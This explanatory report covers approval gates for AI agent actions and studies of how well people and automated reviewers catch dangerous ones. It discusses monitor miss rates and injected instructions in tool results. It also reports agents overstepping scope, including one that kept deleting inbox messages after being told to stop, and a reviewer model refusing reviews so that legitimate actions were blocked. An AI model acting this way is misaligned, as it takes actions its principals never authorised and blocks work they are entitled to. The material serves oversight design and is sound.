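Restarting a step can also send an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to interrupts by their order within the step. Suppose a step asks "The price is over $1,800. Continue?" only when that is true, and then always asks "Pay now?" The manager answers yes to the first question, but the supplier has meanwhile cut the price to $1,790. The restarted step skips the first question and uses the stored "yes" for the second, so the agent pays although nobody has seen the payment question. For this reason, LangChain tells developers not to skip interrupts conditionally.

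Some companies already record approvals in a purchasing system. For them, LangChain recommends looking up the decision in that system when a run resumes, and treating the resumption only as a sign that someone has come back. If the decision is still pending, the step should pause again without submitting a second request.

### Pausing before a tool call in OpenAI's Agents SDK

In OpenAI's SDK, the developer can attach the gate to the tool:

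```python
async def large_payment(_ctx, params, _call_id):
    return quote_total(params["quote"]) > 500

@function_tool(needs_approval=large_payment)
async def pay_supplier(quote: str) -> str:
    return bank.pay(quote)
```

When the model calls `pay_supplier`, the SDK first runs `large_payment`. Q-118 costs more than $500, so the SDK records the call without executing it and returns it in a list of interruptions, with the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. As OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains, the application can then turn the run's state into text and store it in a database. Two days later it reloads the state, marks the call as approved or rejected, and passes the state back to the SDK. The payment code hasn't started when the run pauses, so resuming doesn't repeat any of it.

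If the manager rejects the payment, the application can send the model a reason, such as "Ask SUP-009 for a price first." When several calls are pending, the manager can decide on some and leave the others for later.

Calls that need approval inside a subagent also appear in the outer run's list, so the application has only one place to check. LangGraph is less convenient. If a step calls another graph as a function and that graph pauses, both the calling step and the paused step start again from the beginning, so the developer has to check both for repeated side effects.

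The stored state includes the application's context data, so a password in that data ends up in the database, as OpenAI warns in its JavaScript guide. The agent's code may also change during the wait. If a developer renames the `quote` argument on Tuesday, the call that the manager approves on Wednesday no longer matches the tool's arguments. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the run and keeping the matching code available.

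Some approval gates don't save the run. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes one from a project that builds identity software for agents. The gate sends a notification to a registered device and holds the call open on a short timer, so it suits a manager who can respond right away but not one who is away for days.

### Choosing the rules

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* suggests requiring approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. Under that rule, the purchasing agent can check stock without approval but has to ask before paying. People who see too many requests may start approving them by habit, so requiring approval for everything isn't necessarily safer.

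OpenAI's SDK has automatic checks called guardrails. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer, so a spending check in either place would miss a payment made by an agent in the middle. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every payment, is easy to understand and hard to avoid. A rule that depends on the arguments spares the manager from reviewing small orders, but an agent could make four payments of $460, totaling $1,840, without triggering a $500 threshold. The rule needs to count what the agent has already spent. It should also rely on facts that code can look up rather than on text the model writes. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email needs approval if its subject contains "refund", so an email with the subject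 "Your money is on its way" would go out without review.

The manager may want to change the request instead of just approving or rejecting it. LangGraph lets the application send back an edited version, such as one for 30 chargers instead of 40. OpenAI's basic flow offers only approval or rejection, so the manager has to reject the call with an explanation and wait for the model to make a new one. This is slower, but the new call goes through the normal checks. With direct editing, the developer has to repeat those checks, since Q-118 was a price for 40 chargers and may not apply to 30. LangGraph can validate an edited reply against a typed schema, but if the developer supplies a plain JSON Schema, LangGraph passes it to the application without enforcing it.

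An approval in OpenAI's SDK normally covers one call. With the `always_approve` option, it also covers later calls to the same tool in that run, even if the application saves and reloads the run. This is useful for reading files. With `pay_supplier`, however, approving $1,840 for one supplier would also approve the next payment to another, so the payment request shouldn't offer this option.

The developer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. LangGraph waits indefinitely, which could leave the agent with an expired quote. For sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises failing closed, meaning the action doesn't happen if the review times out. This is sensible for payments too, although the chargers may then arrive late. The application can first send a reminder or ask a deputy. It should also tell the agent whether the manager refused or just didn't reply, because asking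 again is reasonable only if there was no reply.

### Approving an action or a plan

The agent could ask for approval earlier, before it contacts any supplier. It might propose to get prices from all six approved suppliers, choose the cheapest that can deliver by Friday, and pay up to $2,000. One approval would then cover the whole purchase, and the manager could correct a bad approach before the agent spends time on it. But at this point nobody knows which supplier will get the money or how much.

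General Intelligence Systems' *Multi-Turn Conversation*, an A2A tutorial, shows a remote agent asking for this kind of approval. The agent proposes three steps for a research task, waits for input, and continues when the client sends "go ahead" with the same task ID.

A plan written in ordinary language is hard to enforce. AGNTCY argues that the approver should see both the original goal and the specific action, since neither alone is enough to judge by. But the service that carries out the action can check only the action and its target, because the goal is free text. A company that wants to rely on a plan should therefore turn it into limits that code can check. For this purchase, the limits could be an approved supplier, a total of at most $2,000, a single payment, and delivery by 11 December.

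Two 2026 drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, differ in how often an agent's access must be approved. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) has the agent collect all the permissions a workflow needs and ask for them once. This reduces the number of requests, but the manager would have to grant permission to pay before seeing a quote. *AAuth-Protocol* (IETF, 2026) lets an agent describe a "mission" in natural language, and a person or an AI then judges each later access against it. This checks every action but requires many more decisions. Neither draft is a standard yet.

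For the chargers, a person could reasonably approve the plan for gathering quotes and then approve the payment separately, since a bad quote does little harm but a bad payment may be impossible to recover.

### How MCP carries the question

So far the host has determined when to request approval, but the bank's MCP server may also need to request confirmation. Supabase, a database company, told the Model Context Protocol project that it wants its tools to confirm the cost with the user before creating a project, and to check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

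MCP calls a server's request for information from the user an elicitation. Before the July 2026 revision, the server could send one while the original call stayed open, as Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes. Now the server ends the call by returning its question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
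    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Pay SUP-014 $1,840 for 40 chargers (quote Q-118)?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"approve": {"type": "boolean"}},
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
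    "requestState": "k8Zr1c..."
  }
}
```

The client shows the question to the manager and then repeats the original call with the answer, here without some metadata:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "arguments": {"quote": "Q-118"},
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": {"approve": true}
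      }
    },
    "requestState": "k8Zr1c..."
  }
}
```

The `action` can be `accept`, `decline` or `cancel`, where `cancel` means that the user closed the question without choosing. `accept` means only that the user submitted the form. If the manager submits the form with `approve` set to false, the action is still `accept`, so the server has to check both fields.

`requestState` is data that the server sends to the client and gets back with the second call. It can hold everything the server needs to continue, so a different copy of the server can handle that call. Because the data passes through the client, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to assume an attacker may have changed it. If the data affects permissions or business decisions, servers must protect it, for example with a cryptographic code that reveals tampering. They should also tie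 it to the user, a short expiry time, and a fingerprint of the original request.

These measures don't stop a client from sending the same approval twice before it expires, so the server itself must enforce any single-use limit. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* makes the same point about resuming in general. It describes the second call as a retry and quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A payment server should therefore ask for approval before it changes anything, as in LangGraph.

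The short expiry time is also a problem when a manager takes two days to answer. For long waits, the server can use the Tasks extension, which keeps the question on the server until the client sends an answer. But the Model Context Protocol allows servers to discard a task when its time-to-live runs out, and the time-to-live in the earlier stock-count example is only one day (86,400,000 milliseconds).

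For ordinary tool calls, MCP only recommends confirmation prompts and a chance to refuse. Its consent rules are stricter for elicitation, in which a server asks the user for information. The table lists the main elicitation rules from Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026).

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Showing which server is asking | Client MUST |
| Offering clear ways to decline and cancel | Client MUST |
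| Letting the user review and change a form before sending it | Client MUST |
| Making clear what information the server wants and why | Client SHOULD |
| Asking for passwords or payment credentials in a form | Server MUST NOT |
| Showing the full web address and getting consent before opening it | Client MUST |

Even so, the bank can't tell whether the reply came from a person. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the official Ruby client passes each question to a function the developer registered and then repeats the call automatically. That function might ask the manager or always return "accept".

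A bank that needs stronger evidence can use URL mode, in which the client opens a page on the bank's website. The manager logs in and confirms the payment there, and neither the client nor the model may see what the manager enters. Here `accept` means only that the manager agreed to open the page, so when the client repeats the call, the bank checks whether the manager has confirmed the payment and can ask again if not. The bank must also verify that the person on the page is the one who started the request. Otherwise, someone could send the link to a colleague and get that colleague's approval for the wrong payment.

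### How A2A carries the question

When a remote agent needs information, the client agent sends it in another message, as it did with the delivery date. If the task is in the "authorization required" state, the client has to obtain the login or permission that the remote agent lacks.

The client agent may not be able to give that permission either. If it is working on a task for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state. Each agent up the chain can do the same until the request reaches a person, who may find it hard to tell which agent originally made it.

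A2A standardises how an agent pauses for approval, but not what the approval permits. AGNTCY quotes the current draft of the specification, which lets the remote agent, the credential issuer or an extension define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. Under the draft, agents must not treat the pause itself as authorisation, or assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages on the same task. So if the manager lets the supplier's agent look up contract prices for chargers, the two companies still need to agree whether it may look up prices for monitors an hour later.

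The A2A specification classes the "authorization required" state as an interruption, but AG2, another agent framework, reports it as an error, along with failed and rejected tasks. If a developer handles all three the same way, the application may abandon a task that only needed the manager to log in.

### The charger payment from request to receipt

On Monday 7 December, the purchasing agent calls `pay_supplier` with quote Q-118, and the host saves the run. It now has to show the manager a request. OpenAI's sample code would print the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, which here are just `{"quote": "Q-118"}`. Because the tool accepts only a quote number, the manager wouldn't see the amount or the supplier. A better message would be:

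```text
Approve this payment?

Amount:    $1,840.00 in total, paid once
To:        SUP-014, account ending 4471
For:       40 laptop chargers (CHG-65W), quote Q-118
Delivery:  by Friday 11 December
Budget:    $2,000.00
Expires:   Wednesday 9 December, 17:00

If you don't answer by then, the agent will not pay.

[Approve]   [Reject]   [Ask for a change]
```

Code should fill in these fields from the quote and the supplier's record. If the model wrote the message, it might leave out a delivery charge, or follow an instruction hidden in the supplier's reply and describe the payment misleadingly.

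On Tuesday, the supplier adds a $150 delivery charge to Q-118, raising the total to $1,990. On Wednesday morning, the manager opens Monday's message and approves $1,840. When the host resumes the run, `pay_supplier` looks up the current price and pays $1,990.

None of the ordinary safeguards catches this, because the total is still below $2,000 and the approval belongs to the right call, whose only argument is still Q-118. If the bank's server had used MCP to ask the question, a fingerprint of the arguments would match too.

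To prevent this, the host has to store the amount, account, items and expiry time that the manager approved. Just before paying, the code compares these with the current quote. If anything has changed, it doesn't pay and asks for approval again, with the change at the top: "SUP-014 has added $150 for delivery. The new total is $1,990. You approved $1,840." LangChain similarly advises developers to read prices again after a long pause.

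If the details match, the code should pay the approved amount rather than look up the price again, since the supplier could change it between the comparison and the payment. The code sends the quote number as the idempotency key, so a retry after a lost confirmation returns the original receipt.

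## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

An approval gate protects the company only if the manager reads the request before clicking "Approve". Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from programmers, whose coding agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Many programmers now leave these decisions to an automated reviewer, a language model that checks each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

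### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people directly with an automated reviewer. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

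The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the reviewer alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the reviewer missed were also harder for people to spot.

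The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rejection rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' drop may reflect differences between them, since only those who got through many prompts could see a dangerous command that late.

No single flaw in the study is likely to reverse a gap as wide as 13.6% to 89%, but the setting favoured the automated reviewer. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous, so catching them took attention, which doesn't run out in software, rather than special knowledge of the project. Each tester also encountered only one such command, so the study can't show whether some people catch them reliably.

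Anthropic was also testing its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer rejected in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Most importantly, the study compares the reviewer with people clicking through a stream of prompts, not with people checking each action carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes switching to the automated reviewer as "arguably a regression" for people who do check carefully.

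### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove users are careless, because a careful person would also approve nearly all routine commands. Surveys give better evidence that many people don't read the prompts.

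In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Fewer than half (48%) said they read permission requests carefully, while a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People may well understate their own carelessness, so the true figures could be worse. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a manager who approves stock lookups without reading them may still notice a payment request.

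Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not reliably different from the 67% among everyone else. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what causes this difference, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about the risks will make them read approval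 prompts.

Inattention also appears in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

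Many people also turn off the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled. Without automated review, these users would often have no review.

### How an automated reviewer decides

Claude Code handles each action in up to three steps:

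1. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through, such as reading and searching files, along with anything that the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later in version control.
2. A fast filter checks everything else, including shell commands and calls to external tools. The model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
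3. If the filter flags an action, the model takes a slower second look at the same material and reasons before it decides.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks a person.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because they could lead the reviewer to approve a bad action, and the results because they may contain injected instructions. Without the results, though, the reviewer can miss facts it needs. In the charger purchase, such a reviewer would receive the manager's $2,000 limit and the call `pay_supplier {"quote": "Q-118"}`, but not the quote, so it couldn't tell whether the payment was $1,840 or $18,400.

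Work passed to a subagent needs extra checks because the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message in the subagent's context. If the purchasing agent tells a subagent to pay for Q-118, the payment looks authorised there even if the manager asked only for prices. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the subagent gets it, and can block it. It also reviews the subagent's full list of actions at the end, in case something the subagent read misled it. If it finds a problem then, it passes the result on with a warning.

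OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable system. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions reaching outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex runs. The paper warns that this reviewer can make mistakes and should complement good sandbox design and monitoring, not replace them.

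Automated review is now common. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default mode in Claude Code on every plan from version 2.1.283, and Anthropic announced in October that it was extending automated review to most of its Claude apps.

### Error rates in the company's own tests

An automated reviewer can block harmless actions or miss dangerous ones. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March 2026, using real tool calls from its employees' sessions, real cases where an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

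| Test | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions back through. The 17% figure corresponds to about nine misses in a sample of only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but concluded from too little evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

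Even a 0.4% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct blocks if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the reviewer blocks about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. If every block went to a person, they would soon learn to dismiss them, which is a good reason to let the agent try another approach before asking a person.

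In August, Anthropic published results from a further test, in which Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

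Trajectory Labs separately tested prompt injection against three Claude models running with the reviewer, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The setting was less artificial than in the tester study, but users chose their own mode. If people doing riskier work preferred manual approval, that would explain part of the gap.

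### Limits that nobody stated

Independent tests have produced much worse results, on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old files without exact instructions about which ones. Of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope, 81% went ahead. One reason was that the reviewer never checks edits to project files, which made up 37% of the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed.

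*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, explains much of this failure. It tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent proposed deleting some that belonged to a colleague. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

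The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92%, depending on the product, to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, and a real user may not think of every limit in advance.

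Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. Misses stayed about the same for Qwen Code, rose slightly for Codex, and fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 for Claude Code. Claude Code's misses fell only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever it had to review an action a second time, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134. Claude Code's usual reviewer was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, so a single approval from it is weaker evidence than it may appear.

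Some actions name only an identifier, such as a job number. Yang and colleagues tested reviewers using a common procedure modelled on Qwen Code's reviewer. Reviewers that were told the limits but not shown earlier tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they could also read those results. Likewise, an automated reviewer checking a payment that names only quote Q-118 needs the amount and the supplier, just as the manager does.

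These tests cover a kind of mistake that Anthropic's tester study left out. An automated reviewer can notice a command that would be dangerous in almost any project, but it can't know that the finance team has stopped using SUP-014 unless somebody tells it, whereas the office manager may know. This kind of knowledge is a person's main advantage, and a study that uses only clearly dangerous commands doesn't test it.

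### Better prompts and standing rules

The request can make a dangerous action hard to notice. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records.

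In the experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a conventional approval prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. A fourth design presented the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in one place, and approvals fell to 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of the last step is uncertain, since the interval for the adjusted difference runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

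The extra information in the fourth design raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds, and lowered approvals of harmless requests from 92% to 86%. These drawbacks are acceptable for a few payments a week but not for hundreds of shell commands a day.

Another approach is to ask people less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. For a second group, a model let routine actions through and sent the rest to the user, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10. Those 10 included all 7 overreaching actions, but the group blocked only 54% of them.

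A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, mainly because 81% of their rules were "ask" and they usually approved when the assistant asked. People may have welcomed some of these actions. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't call for it, while only 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

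The share of bad actions that people catch varies widely between these experiments:

| People and prompt | Bad actions among the requests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers, ordinary prompt | One per coding session | 13.6% |
| 20 volunteers, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| 34 non-developers, plain-language prompt | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| 20 volunteers, prompt stating the consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% |

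One likely reason is that people look harder when bad requests are common and the session is short. The experiments also differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of a bad action, so they can't show whether this is the cause. But in real work dangerous actions are rare and prompts are frequent, so the 13.6% figure is a better guide to everyday behavior than the others. The higher figures suggest how well people can do when they expect dangerous actions.

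### Actions and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that the company introduced plan approval because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. A plan lets users judge the overall strategy, which the company finds they most want a say in.

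The contrast shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more danger in them. A user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or because another design would be neater. Rejection rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of its coding plans. It also cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. Some participants in *Waypoint* checked the agent's code less carefully because they assumed the agent would stick to the plan.

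### Watching and interrupting

A person can also let the agent work without asking permission and step in when something looks wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls this real-time monitoring and distinguishes it from setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing the result afterwards.

As users gain experience, they seem to approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping.

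Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. This is plausible, but a higher interruption rate could also mean that the agent makes more mistakes that need correcting once people stop checking actions in advance. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also differ from those who quit early.

People seem to interrupt agents mostly to keep the work on track. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of developers watch their agents' output and intervene when needed. Asked why, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. None of these figures measures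 how many dangerous actions people missed.

In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The participants fixed 28 of 71 of these hidden faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, and a busy supervisor may not have that extra time. Seeing a visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

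The participants could inspect the code for as long as they liked, but someone monitoring a live agent has to notice a bad action and stop it in time. Ting Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and kept going when told to stop. Interrupting works well when an agent spends half an hour making reversible edits to a document, but not when it calls `pay_supplier`, which finishes in a second.

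### Which actions should still go to a person

In Anthropic's tester study, human approval caught only 6 extra commands, but the testers had mostly stopped reading the requests. If they had caught half of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, the two together would have stopped about 94.5% of the dangerous commands. Whether people can do that well in practice is unknown, but human approval is worth trying for actions where one mistake would be very harmful, provided that the company keeps requests rare and informative.

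When Anthropic made automated review the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar safeguards in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk operations.

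High-stakes actions may also be rare enough that reviewing only those would avoid most of the fatigue. In Anthropic's February analysis of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as classified by Claude. About half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be higher in a purchasing department. At 0.8%, an agent that makes 250 tool calls a day would need a person's approval about twice if only irreversible calls required it.

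## How agents' actions are recorded and audited

If an agent makes 250 tool calls a day and a person approves two of them, the company depends on records to learn what happened in the other 248. Different people need different things from those records. If the agent pays $1,990 after a manager approved $1,840, the developer wants to see every step that led to the payment, including what the model had read. An operator monitoring the agents needs to see a few figures quickly, such as costs, errors and the number of payments in the last hour. An auditor who asks six months later who authorised the payment needs a record that covers every payment and that nobody could have changed without detection. Developers can often work from a sample of runs and delete it after a month.

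### Traces and spans

Most frameworks record a run as a trace, which consists of spans. Each span covers one step, such as a call to the model or a tool, and has a name, a start and end time, a status, and attributes such as the model's name. It also contains the trace's ID, its own ID, and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. Software uses the parent IDs to arrange the spans in a tree. Here is the charger purchase, with the quote coming from the supplier's agent through A2A:

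```text
invoke_agent purchasing-agent         Monday
├─ chat                               model asks for check_stock
├─ execute_tool check_stock
│  └─ tools/call check_stock          company's MCP server
├─ chat                               model asks for ask_supplier
├─ execute_tool ask_supplier
│  └─ SendMessage                     A2A task-7f3: needs a delivery date
├─ chat                               model supplies the date
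├─ execute_tool ask_supplier
│  └─ SendMessage                     A2A task-7f3: quote Q-118, $1,840
├─ chat                               model asks for pay_supplier
├─ approval requested                 host saves the run and stops
└─ invoke_agent purchasing-agent      Wednesday
   ├─ approval received
   ├─ execute_tool pay_supplier
   │  └─ tools/call pay_supplier      bank's MCP server
   └─ chat                            model writes to the manager
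```

The nesting helps a developer locate a delay. If `execute_tool check_stock` takes 20 seconds and the server's span inside it takes one second, the delay arises outside the stock system.

Another machine may resume the run on Wednesday, so the host has to save the trace ID and the parent span's ID with the checkpoint. Otherwise the payment starts a new trace that isn't connected to the quote.

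This tree wouldn't show why a payment was $1,990, because `pay_supplier` takes only the quote number as an argument. The developer would need to add a span inside the tool that records the price lookup and the price it returned.

### Built-in tracing and OpenTelemetry

OpenAI's Agents SDK records model calls, tool calls, handoffs and guardrails by default, along with their inputs and outputs. OpenAI advises developers to use these records, called traces, first for debugging and then for evaluation. LangGraph can send traces to LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service. Google's and Microsoft's frameworks can produce traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how programs record what they do. Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability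 Stack* (Smith, 2026).

A common format lets a company send traces from several frameworks to one monitoring system, but the fields must also mean the same thing in every trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operation names such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and attributes for the agent's ID and version. They also distinguish the model that the application requested from the model that responded, since the two can differ when a provider points a general model name to a newer version.

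These conventions aren't finished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August. On 4 December, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so names can change. At least one apparently has, since the count of newly cached tokens is `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens` in the older text and `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens` in Holloran's code. A dashboard that uses the old name would show nothing. Developers should keep to a fixed version and test new versions before upgrading.

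Each framework also needs code to produce the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes writing this code as substantial engineering work. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

A correctly named field can still contain the wrong number. Suppose two model calls, one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic, each read 20,000 tokens, 18,000 of them from a cache. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes the cached ones and Anthropic's doesn't, so OpenAI reports 20,000 and Anthropic reports 2,000. OpenTelemetry's field for input tokens should contain the total. If a developer copies each provider's number into it unchanged, an operator comparing costs will see a tenfold difference that doesn't exist.

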